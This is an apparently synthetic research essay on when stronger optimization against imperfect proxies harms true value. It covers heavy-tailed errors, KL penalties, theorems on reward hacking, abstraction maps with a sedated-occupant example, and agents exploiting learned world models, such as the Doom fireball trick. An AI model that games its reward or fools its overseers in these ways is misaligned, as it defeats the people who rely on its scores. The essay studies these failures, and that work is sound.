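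## Does stronger optimization always make the outcome worse?

A bound on how bad the result can get may grow as the search gets stronger, but that doesn't show that the result itself gets worse, because it may be much better than the bound. The optimizer's curse implies that the chosen option will be worth less than its score, but not that a weaker search would have found a better one.

A simple model of optimization pressure makes the question precise. The agent picks at random among all options whose proxy value is at least t, and more pressure means a higher t. (Taking the best of n options is roughly like choosing t so that one option in n clears it.) What happens to the average true value,

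E[G | P ≥ t],

as t rises? The answer depends mostly on how often the proxy makes very large errors, and on which options it makes them about.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability of values above x, for large x. In a normal distribution, each equal increase in x cuts this probability by a larger fraction. Fewer than 1% of values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it. In a power law where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, 51% of values above 4 are also above 5, and 97% of values above 100 are also above 101.

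The exponential distribution lies on the border. Its tail shrinks by the same factor with every extra point. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or in symbols if

e^(kx) × Pr(X > x) → ∞ for every k > 0.

Otherwise it is light-tailed. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

The difference matters when two independent quantities add up to a large sum, as true value and error do in a high score. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains this with contour plots. If both quantities are normally distributed, a large sum most likely comes from a moderately large amount of each, whereas if they have heavy tails, one of them usually makes up nearly all of it.

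### Three errors with the same average and spread

Suppose half of all plans for a room have a true value of 10 and half have a true value of 0. A plan's proxy score is its true value plus an error that doesn't depend on the plan, with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 4.33. The table gives the average true value of the plans whose proxy scores clear each threshold, for three error distributions. In the power-law column, the chance of an error above x is (5/(5 + x))³.

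| Threshold t | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.1 |

The correlation between proxy and true value over all plans is 0.76 in every column, so it doesn't show how the columns differ. At a threshold of 10, the power law even looks best.

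To score 30, a good plan needs an error of 20 and a worthless one needs an error of 30. With normal errors, the larger error is about 250,000 times rarer, so practically everything that scores 30 is good. With the power law, it is less than three times rarer. At a threshold of 1,000, the two kinds of plan need errors of 990 and 1,000, which are almost equally likely, and the score no longer carries any information about the plan. One plan in 8 million scores that high, which is within reach of a large search. (With normal errors, no search would ever find a score of 100.)

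*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies the same comparison to language models, using 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. How often the top-scoring response was correct depended on the tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect responses. In some settings, accuracy did not rise steadily with more samples.

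*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives general results for a proxy that equals the goal plus an independent discrepancy. Its measure is the correlation between proxy and goal among the options that score highest on the proxy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, this correlation falls to zero, but extremely slowly. When the discrepancy's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, selection stays useful by this measure until the agent is choosing about one option in 5 × 10²¹. Even then, the average goal value of the selected options keeps rising as selection gets stricter.

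For a bounded goal and a power-law discrepancy, the correlation between score and true value becomes negative among the top-scoring plans. In the table's example, the good plans that score at least 20 average 27.5 and the worthless ones average 32.5, because large power-law errors tend to overshoot the cutoff in proportion to their size. Among these plans, a higher score is evidence of a worse plan. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that if the overall correlation is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

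If the goal also has a power-law tail, the result depends on whether the goal or the discrepancy has the thicker tail. The proxy becomes an increasingly good guide to the goal among the highest-scoring options if the goal's tail is thicker. If the discrepancy's tail is thicker, the correlation between proxy and goal again turns negative, though perhaps very late. In one of their plots, this happens only when the agent selects about one option in 4 million, and more optimization helps until then.

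Independence also limits the damage, as *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical sequel to the LessWrong post, shows in a short proof. If the error is fixed at x, the total reaches t only when the true value is at least t − x, and selecting for that cannot lower the average true value. This holds for every x, so selection is never worse on average than a random choice. The power-law column therefore falls back to 5 but no lower.

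### When the error depends on the option

An abstraction map's errors aren't independent of the true value, because the details that make the map wrong, such as a sedative, often make the state bad too.

Stronger optimization can make the outcome worse even when every error is light-tailed and averages zero. As before, suppose ordinary plans are worth 5 and have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, while exotic plans are worth 0 and have normal errors with a standard deviation of 5. If one plan in 1,000 is exotic, a random plan is worth almost exactly 5 on average. Plans that score at least 8 are worth 4.8 on average, those that score at least 9 are worth 2.3, and those that score at least 10 are worth 0.06. An agent that searches about 43,000 plans to find a score of at least 10 therefore does far worse than one that picks at random.

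Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that this holds generally for normal errors. The log-probability that a plan worth G reaches a high score t is roughly −(t − G)²/(2σ²), where σ is the spread of its error. The spread sets the coefficient of t², while the plan's value affects only lower-order terms, so for large enough t the plans with the largest spread are the most likely to reach t, whatever they are worth. Strong selection then picks the best plans if they have the largest spread, but does worse than random choice if the worst plans do. In simulations where the spread was largest for bad options, a proxy with a ranking accuracy of 83% still led to worse results as the search grew.

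If the discrepancy has heavy tails, stronger optimization can make the outcome worse without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy has the same mean and variance at every value of the goal, but a slightly thicker tail where that value is lower. As the threshold rises, the average value of the goal goes to minus infinity.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and define four outcomes.

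| Case | What happens as the threshold rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, which goes to its maximum | Power-law goal with a thinner-tailed error |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but the goal still goes to its maximum | Normal errors in the room |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Exponential or power-law errors in the room |
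| Strong | The goal goes to its minimum | Ordinary and exotic plans |

The 2024 paper uses "strong" for any case in which further selection harms the goal, including the power-law column, but the 2025 paper uses it only when the goal falls to its minimum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two kinds of dependence. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For high thresholds the average goal is then about

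t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, each extra point of threshold adds 0.8 points of true value if c is 0, about 0.7 if c is 0.3, and about 1.08 if c is −0.3. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is positive and the effect is benign. The fraction can be negative if the error varies more and moves strongly against the goal, but then the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated from the start, which ordinary testing would reveal. Exotic plans are more troublesome because they hardly affect the overall correlation.

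Their other example has an exponential goal, which can't fall below zero, and a power-law error that tends to be large when the goal is small. The average goal goes to zero, which is the strong case. With a lighter-tailed error, it falls faster as the threshold rises, but high thresholds are also harder to reach. If we instead measure selection by the share of options that clear the threshold, the difference disappears, and selecting the top thousandth leaves an average goal of about 0.001 either way.

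### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers who train language models on learned rewards usually don't let them maximize freely. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a trusted policy, normally the model before this training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

Σ π(a) × log[π(a)/π₀(a)],

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a and π₀(a) is its probability under the trusted policy. This is the average logarithm of the density ratio. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it gives no protection when the scores are heavy-tailed. For any target, however high, and any limit on the divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

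Suppose that under the trusted policy the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. The agent follows this policy, except that it raises the chance of a score above some very high t.

| Scores above | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in average score | Divergence | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10 trillion |

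The same gain incurs a smaller penalty as the actions become rarer and more extreme, because the penalty multiplies the logarithm of the huge density ratio by a tiny probability. This does not work with normally distributed scores, where producing a score 1,000 standard deviations above the mean 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000.

If the high scores come from error and true value is light-tailed, the agent gains almost no true value, because it acts nearly the same as the trusted policy. Kwa and colleagues call this lack of benefit from optimization catastrophic Goodhart, though it need not be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. They stress that such policies are only one family of high scorers, and that training dynamics determine whether an agent finds them. If error and true value are instead independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit,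 relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit.

The weakness comes from averaging logarithms. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which gives large density ratios more weight. The paper proves that this penalty limits the rise in the score even for heavy tails, as long as they are thinner than a power law. However, even a modest score can consist of error.

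### Which case fits a map between human and AI models?

If V is bounded, as comfort is on a scale from 0 to 10, then V(τ(s)) is bounded too. Neither can have a heavy tail, and no error can exceed the length of the scale. Kwa and colleagues mention bounded rewards as a way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. But the bound has to apply to each outcome. If designers cap only the average score, an agent with heavy-tailed scores can reach the cap by taking rare extreme actions and otherwise following the trusted policy.

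A bound also doesn't make the top scores trustworthy. The thresholded score stops at 10, so the outcome depends on which of the states that score 10 the agent picks. Perhaps 99.9% of such rooms are comfortable in ordinary life. But an agent that also saves energy picks the one that uses the least, and that room contains a sedated occupant. Bounding also has a drawback if the true value isn't bounded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a huge one.

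A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that modeling a proxy as value plus noise is too artificial. People choose a proxy because it works in an ordinary domain, and outside that domain it may be unrelated to the goal. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifeless replicas of people than actual people. An abstraction map fits this description well, because a concept such as "occupant" or "smile" works with small errors until it stops applying, and then the error jumps. In the threshold model, such jumps behave like the exotic plans. They are rare and barely affect the average error, but they determine the outcome if they can produce the highest scores.

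Confining the map's large errors to poor options helps only if the errors are too small to lift those options above the good ones. For example, if the proxy never overrated an exotic plan by more than 4 points, a threshold of 5 would remove all exotic plans. Without such a limit, errors about poor options are the most harmful kind. In a mild example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is perfect except for options with true values between −1 and 1, which get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. At high thresholds, nearly every option that passes is one of these mediocre ones, because an error as large as the threshold is far more likely than a true value that large. The average true value of the options that pass therefore returns to zero.

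Dependence can also help. According to the LessWrong post, complicated plans are likely to have both larger effects and larger evaluation errors, but some very good plans, such as formal proofs, are easy to check. For a map like τ, dependence seems more likely to hurt, since saving resources on the details the map omits both raises the score and lowers the true value. This argument is about typical cases and doesn't rule out maps whose errors are harmless. *Take Goodhart Seriously* goes further, arguing that the strong case is the plausible default and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

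### What would settle it

The tail of the scores is the easiest thing to measure. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and the larger one's scores on 16,000 language-model responses looked roughly normal. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, but the best one they found would not make the trick above work, because producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 at a divergence of about 13. Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a model to attack one with arbitrary sequences of tokens, under a Kullback-Leibler penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail. The tail measured before optimization may therefore differ from the tail during optimization.

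*Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts the selection rule for each prompt using the Hill estimator, a standard tool that infers the thickness of a tail from the few most extreme values in a sample. The estimator doesn't need true values, but without them it can't distinguish a tail of excellent responses from a tail of errors. Gui and colleagues tested whether the spread of the top scores predicts where limiting the search would help, and it did worse than chance.

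What matters is the average true value at each rank of the proxy. Write Q(u) for the average true value of options whose score is higher than a fraction u of all scores. The expected true value of the best of n options is then

∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du.

As n grows, the weight n × u^(n−1) concentrates near u = 1. With 64 options, about half of it lies in the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that more search can lower the true value only if Q decreases somewhere. They estimated the high-score end of this curve for 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, responses in the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six were in code generation.

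Such estimates provide little information about searches over more options than the sample contains. A defect in the top millionth of scores can change the expected result of a search over 1,000 options by at most 0.1% of the range of true values, but over a million options it can change the expected result by up to 63% of that range.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that samples of the error are often biased and make it hard to tell whether the error depends on the goal. Testing an abstraction map is harder still because someone has to supply the true value of the highest-scoring states. If the people who label those states also judge comfort by the absence of complaints, they will record the sedated occupant as comfortable, and the measured curve won't turn down.

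## Can any error bound be enough for an arbitrarily strong optimizer?

A worst-case bound can be enough if it covers every action the agent could take. If no action's score differs from its true value by more than B, the agent's regret is at most 2B, however many actions it searches.

For an abstraction map, B must include the translation error. If B is calculated from α, the value of L must hold for every state the agent can reach. The guarantee is of little use unless 2B is small compared with what is at stake.

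One optimizer can be stronger than another because it searches the same actions more thoroughly or because it has more actions to choose from. A more thorough search doesn't weaken the guarantee, but a larger set of actions can, because adding actions can raise the largest error over the set and can't lower it.

### New actions

The earlier agent predicts in detail and scores occupants as comfortable if they don't complain. While it controls only heaters, τ is right about every plan, and the agent chooses even heating no matter how hard it searches. Once it can get a sedative, the worst-case error rises from 0 to 10 and the regret from 0 to 7. Testing every possible heater setting could not have revealed this.

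A proof can sometimes replace testing. A room with a thousand bulbs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings, too many to try, but we can prove from the low-level model's equation for the light that the number of shining bulbs predicts the light correctly in every setting. The proof covers only what the low-level model represents, though. That model has no variable for paint, so its equation becomes false if someone paints a shining bulb black.

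Nobody has a comparable equation for translation error. Proving a limit on t would require a formal statement of the value people would give each state if they understood it. Designers who had such a statement could give it to the agent directly.

New actions can also make an estimate of L too small. At ordinary room temperatures, an error of 2°C might lower comfort by a point at most. Near the temperature at which the occupant would die, the same error can kill them. An estimate of L from ordinary rooms therefore becomes useless once the agent can produce such extreme temperatures.

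### Long plans

An error can look small and still be large relative to what is at stake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper, studies proxies that give some reward for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards what people want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the real goal is worth 100 points but each round trip takes 1,000 steps. The best possible agent then earns an average of 0.1 points per step. If the proxy also gives 1 point for every step spent at the instrumental goal, its error per step is only 1% of the value of reaching the real goal. But an agent that maximizes the proxy will stay at the instrumental goal forever, because it earns ten times as much there, and will produce nothing of value. The bound allows a loss of 2 points per step, which is twenty times the 0.1 points that the best agent could earn.

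Prediction errors also add up over long plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares the true model of a process with the one used for planning. After any action, the probabilities the two models give to any event at the next step differ by at most δ. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and γ is again the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. The effective horizon h is 1/(1 − γ), and no plan's total weighted reward can exceed h.

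The paper calculates how long the horizon can be before the models may confidently disagree, meaning that each of them prefers a different plan by more than some margin ε. Solving its formula for the margin gives

ε = h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

With δ at 1%, the largest possible disagreement grows as follows.

| Effective horizon | Largest margin of disagreement | Share of the most a plan can earn |
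|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 100 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 909 | 91% |

The result is tight, meaning some pair of models reaches these margins. An agent that plans ten times further ahead needs a model about ten times as accurate to keep the same share.

This result applies only roughly to the consistency error of an abstraction map, because both models in the theorem have the same states, whereas the human model merges many states of the AI's model. For example, what happens next in a room with a mean temperature of 21°C depends on how the heat is distributed, so the true process may have no fixed transition probabilities between the human model's states. The theorem also doesn't cover translation error, because both models use the same, correct reward function.

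### Proxies that never reverse a preference

A designer might want not only low regret but also a proxy that never ranks the worse of two policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) above the better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies this standard. It defines a proxy and a true reward function as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

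In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points. The proxy gives 1 point for each room, so it scores cleaning the attic and the bedroom higher than cleaning only the kitchen, even though those two rooms are worth 2.5 points together and the kitchen is worth 3. This makes the pair of reward functions hackable, which it would not be if the kitchen were worth 2 points.

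Even with the hackable proxy, a robot with enough time cleans all three rooms, as it should. The robot loses half a point only if it must choose between cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the other two rooms.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. In the simplest version of the argument, suppose a proxy correctly scores the best policy at 10 and the worst at 0, but gives 6 to a third policy worth 5. An agent could flip a biased coin at the start, following the best policy 55% of the time and the worst otherwise. This mixture is worth 5.5 and scores 5.5, so the proxy wrongly ranks it below the third policy. However small the error in the third policy's score, some mixture has a value between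 that score and the policy's true value, so the proxy misranks the two.

Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains all small variations on some policy. On a finite set, by contrast, they prove that some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that their proof needs, which excludes only unusual cases.)

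The function V∘τ is a reward function on low-level states, so the theorem applies directly to an agent that scores with an abstraction map. If translation error changes the ranking of policies at all, the pair is hackable. For an agent that plans in the human model, the error is in the predictions, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the corresponding result. When a slight change to a policy makes it better according to one model and worse according to the other, the old and new policies form a reversal. The paper shows that if no slight change to any policy creates a reversal, the two models must rank all policies alike. In this setting, even a finite set of policies does not guarantee in general that an interesting safe model exists.

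These theorems rule out perfect rankings but not useful error bounds. In the coin-flipping example, the proxy's worst error is 1 point and the reversal costs half a point, well within the limit of 2. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the demand for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive" and mentions research that instead uses a worst-case bound, requiring the proxy to stay within a constant of the true reward everywhere. Skalse and colleagues agree that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts cases where the proxy underrates some complex and wonderful behaviour, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, even though an agent optimizing the proxy is unlikely to come across it.

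### When the map leaves out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several attributes that people value, all of which compete for limited resources. A robot optimizes a fixed proxy that depends on only some of them. If its optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes.

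They illustrate this with a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the designers put into the proxy, optimizing that proxy eventually makes the total lower than it was at the start.

A smaller example comes from the philosopher Sven Neth, who examines their model in *Against Proxy Optimization*. True value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, and resources limit them by

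2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent that counts only happiness pushes beauty to its minimum. Neth sets this minimum at 0, and the other rows of the table show what would happen if beauty could fall further.

| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness reached | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

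The agent gives up a hundred points of beauty for 0.07 points of happiness, because beauty doesn't affect its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that losses like this can exceed any limit if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and the world satisfies a condition called compactness. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually either run out of resources or make things worse than any given level.

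Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm at the actual lower limits. If both attributes start at 2, the agent in the first row of the table raises their total from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes any value function with a lower limit. If there is a worst possible world, compactness fails, but an agent that ignores beauty can still do a lot of damage.

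Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every best state has some omitted feature above its minimum, so an agent that drives all omitted features to their minimum can't reach a best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. If this holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. In the example, Actual Balance holds if both attributes start at 3, because 6 is more than 4.25, but not if they start at 2. Both conditions work for value functions with a lower limit, but neither specifies how soon the harm arrives.

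The ten-cell room fits this picture well. A map that averages the cells omits evenness, which competes with everything else for energy because it requires a fan. The agent that plans in the human model produces a hot corner worth −1, when leaving the room unheated would have been worth 0. The sedated occupant fits less obviously, since the human model includes comfort and τ only assigns it the wrong value. But Neth points out that the first of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems requires only a proxy that rises with whatever it counts, so one can treat the absence of complaints as the counted feature and real comfort as the omitted one.

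All of this is consistent with the 2B guarantee. In Neth's example, the proxy's error is the beauty it ignores. When beauty can fall to −100, the proxy overrates the final state by 100 points, so an unlimited loss requires an unlimited error. In ordinary states beauty might vary by only a point or two, so ignoring it causes little error, but the theorem shows how a strong optimizer can turn that omission into a large loss.

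The results also assume that the agent can change the omitted attributes and that nobody ever changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy gains exactly as much as true utility. People can then guide the robot to the best state by repeatedly choosing new proxies under this restriction. Neth objects that the restriction would require measuring attributes people left out because they couldn't measure them. It is even harder to meet with an abstraction, because τ discards almost every detail about the air and any heater changes nearly all of those details. Someone would first have to know which discarded details matter.

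### How much information does a safe goal need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much designers would have to tell a highly capable agent about their preferences when its goals depend only on outcomes. They compare two robots. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and leave the world much as it was. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward function can act effectively but has no information about what people want, so it may rearrange the world into something worthless. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an outcome whose value is below some threshold between the values of these two outcomes.

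Their theorem gives the minimum information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D / p

A capable agent that tries to bring about a particular outcome has some chance of succeeding, averaged over the environments it might face. Here p is that chance for the outcome where it is highest. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coin flips. One lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with a probability slightly above the average result of maximizing a random goal.

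If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits. The designers need something like a list of a billion alternatives, because any single safe outcome they describe will almost certainly be impossible in the environment the agent meets.

This number depends on strong assumptions. The designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and knowing which outcomes are possible doesn't help anyone predict which are good. Most importantly, the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so learning that one warm room is pleasant provides no information about the next.

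An abstraction map τ lets one judgement cover an enormous number of outcomes, because all low-level states that τ translates to the same high-level state get the same score. Marklund and colleagues have a second theorem for such cases. It divides the outcomes into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent. It then replaces p with the chance of reaching any outcome in a group.

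They argue that the requirement can stay just as large, but their calculation assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. That seems wrong for something like a warm room. A capable agent can produce some warm room almost anywhere, even though any exact arrangement of its molecules may be practically unattainable. If p is one half, the minimum falls from 4 billion bits to 8 bits.

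Such a low minimum doesn't prove that 8 bits would be enough, because the theorem treats the groups as known and leaves out the information needed to specify them. For an AI that doesn't already have human concepts, that missing information is the abstraction map itself. The second theorem also applies only if value is constant within each group, and it isn't if "comfortable" covers both a contented occupant and a sedated one. The bit count is therefore a serious obstacle for reward functions without shared concepts, but we can infer much less from it about an agent with a good map.

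Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designers supply, there is a proxy of that size and some limited strength of optimization at which the agent does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The theorem holds as long as some of the equally promising uninformed policies turn out better than others. It doesn't specify the right strength, which depends on the proxy and the environment.

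### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can predict when further optimization will become harmful. Training does not produce a perfect maximizer of its own objective, since models have limited capacity, data are finite and training stops before it finds the best solution. The objective also differs from what the developers want, so even a good bound on the training error doesn't limit the loss of true value. Predicting when harm begins would require knowing how the gap between this proxy and the developers' goal is distributed, and the paper holds that this can't be known because nobody can express the goal mathematically.

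The last step needs more support, because people can judge many outcomes without having a formula for their values, and those judgements provide evidence about the gap. Neth considers a strategy that requires even less, in which people only notice whether things are getting better or worse and stop the agent when they get worse. But people then stop the agent only after things have started to get worse, which is acceptable for a chilly room but not for an irreversible disaster. The strategy also fails if the agent's plan fools the people watching.

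The point at which an abstraction map fails may depend little on how strongly the agent optimizes. In the room example, the harm begins when the agent gains access to the sedative, not when it searches harder. Someone who knew that τ relies on complaints could have predicted this without statistics.

### Could easy cases settle all the others?

People can check τ only in situations they understand. Some alignment researchers have explored what would follow if an automatic method could extend a concept, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, from these easy cases to harder ones. The method would be guaranteed never to answer yes when the truth is no, although it might wrongly answer no. It would also be guaranteed to answer yes correctly in at least one case outside the easy ones.

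A one-sided guarantee that a score never overrates an action would be very useful with a strong optimizer. The chosen action would be worth at least its score, however many actions the agent searched. The remaining errors could only make the agent miss good plans.

The researchers noticed that one could apply such a method repeatedly, adding the newly answered cases to the easy set after each round. The combined system answers yes if any round does, so it still never gives a wrong yes. If, for every larger set of cases, one can find an AI model whose internal computations contain enough information for another extension, the process could continue until it answers every case correctly. The researchers did not prove that it would get that far, but if it did, a finite set of easy cases would determine the concept in every case.

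The researchers consider this implausible, because how a concept should extend to strange situations depends on what people want from it. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. Doing the same to a diamond makes no difference to its owner. A method that extends "healthy" and "diamond" correctly would have to account for this difference, even though its training data contained only answers to factual questions about ordinary cases. They suspect that no method can offer both guarantees from such data, but they have no proof.

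Critics reply that the argument assumes too much. If the larger sets of cases include mirrored dogs, there is little reason to believe that a suitable AI model always exists, so it isn't surprising that assuming one leads to a strange conclusion. The method could also answer "ambiguous", and a planner could then choose only plans that get a clear yes. Many cases that are hard for people to label aren't ambiguous, such as a robbery in which a perfect fake replaces the diamond. Extending the concept to those cases may require no further knowledge of human values.

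The researchers answer that recognizing when to stop also depends on values. Turning a dog around and mirror-imaging it are both simple geometrical operations, but the first is harmless and the second is fatal. A rule against mirror images would cover this case, but another of the same kind would turn up.

This dispute is specifically about translation error in abstraction maps, which consistency checks miss. The critics seem right that a map could be reliable well beyond the easy cases without being reliable everywhere. But the argument for repeating the method depends on a guarantee with no exceptions. If each round had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a wrong yes, a thousand rounds would have a 63% chance of introducing at least one, which may be enough for an optimizer to exploit.

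## What has happened when optimizers were given imperfect models?

Training an agent inside a learned model of its environment tests prediction error fairly directly. If the agent scores well in the model but badly in the real environment, and both are scored the same way, the gap comes from errors in the model's predictions. Experiments with learned reward models test something closer to translation error, because the agent's output is fully known and only its value is uncertain.

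### Learning inside a model of a game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters in a scenario from the video game Doom. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. Another learned to use the current numbers and the player's move to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller then practised entirely within these predictions before it played the real game.

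This closely resembles a causal abstraction, with the compressing network as τ and the predicting network as the high-level model. Both scores measure survival in the same way, so any gap between them is a prediction error.

In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing any fireballs in some games. It could also move so that a fireball disappeared as it began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that such a policy usually reaches states unlike those in the training data, where the model is wrong. They add that the controller could read the predicting network's internal state, which made weaknesses easier to find.

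They then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the predictions contain.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived almost to the limit in the model, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which scored 210. The simulated monsters never fired at that temperature, whatever the agent did, so practically every policy got a top score and the training had nothing to select for. The disappearing fireballs are a better example of an optimizer finding errors than this row, because the agent had to move in a particular way to produce them.

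At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the model where it had practiced. But Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by testing agents in the real game.

### Robots that plan in learned models

Researchers now use much larger world models to train and control robots, and the same weakness remains. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, notes that optimization tends to favor the model's errors in regions where the model had no training data. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes earlier evidence that a robot policy can learn from a world model's hallucinated events as if they were real.

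Policies optimized in an imperfect model can still perform very well in reality. In *World4RL* (2025), a robot arm refined its skills using only imagined experience and then succeeded in 93.3% of real trials, averaged over six tasks. The training data for each task included 50 human demonstrations, 50 attempts by a partly trained policy and 50 random attempts, so the model had presumably seen many failures before the policy began to optimize against it. The real trials also started from a fixed arrangement of the scene and robot, which limited how far the policy could stray from familiar situations.

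*Dream-MPC* (2026) looked for exploitation of model errors in a simulated task where a two-part pendulum has to swing upright. Over 30 test episodes, the predicted and actual returns differed little. The paper tentatively attributes this to the agent predicting only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which gives errors little time to build up.

Replanning from new observations doesn't always help much. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that saw only the first real observation and then relied on its own predictions for up to 100 steps. It succeeded in 23% of episodes when it looked five steps ahead. A fresh observation after every step raised that to only 30%, while looking thirty steps ahead without fresh observations raised it to 36%. Accumulated prediction error therefore can't be the whole problem. A short imagined path is also hard to compare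 with a distant goal, so a planner can fail because it doesn't search far enough ahead, even if it doesn't exploit any errors in its model.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested whether released robot world models can distinguish good actions from bad ones. They took successful demonstrations and changed the actions partway through, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early. They then carried out the altered actions to see which failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a released model gave 79% of 484 confirmed failures a value above 0.5, the researchers' threshold for predicted success. Given one success and one failure, the model would have rated the success higher 49.7% of the time, which is about chance.

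The same model completed 98.4% of the tasks in that set when it controlled the robot, presumably because it rarely proposed bad actions. A planner that searched widely and trusted the predicted values would not have that protection. Xu and colleagues did not run such a planner, so their result shows a prediction error that an optimizer could exploit but does not measure how much the optimizer's performance would suffer.

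On another set of tasks, the model overrated only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave low values to 99.7% of successes, which a count of overestimates alone would not show.

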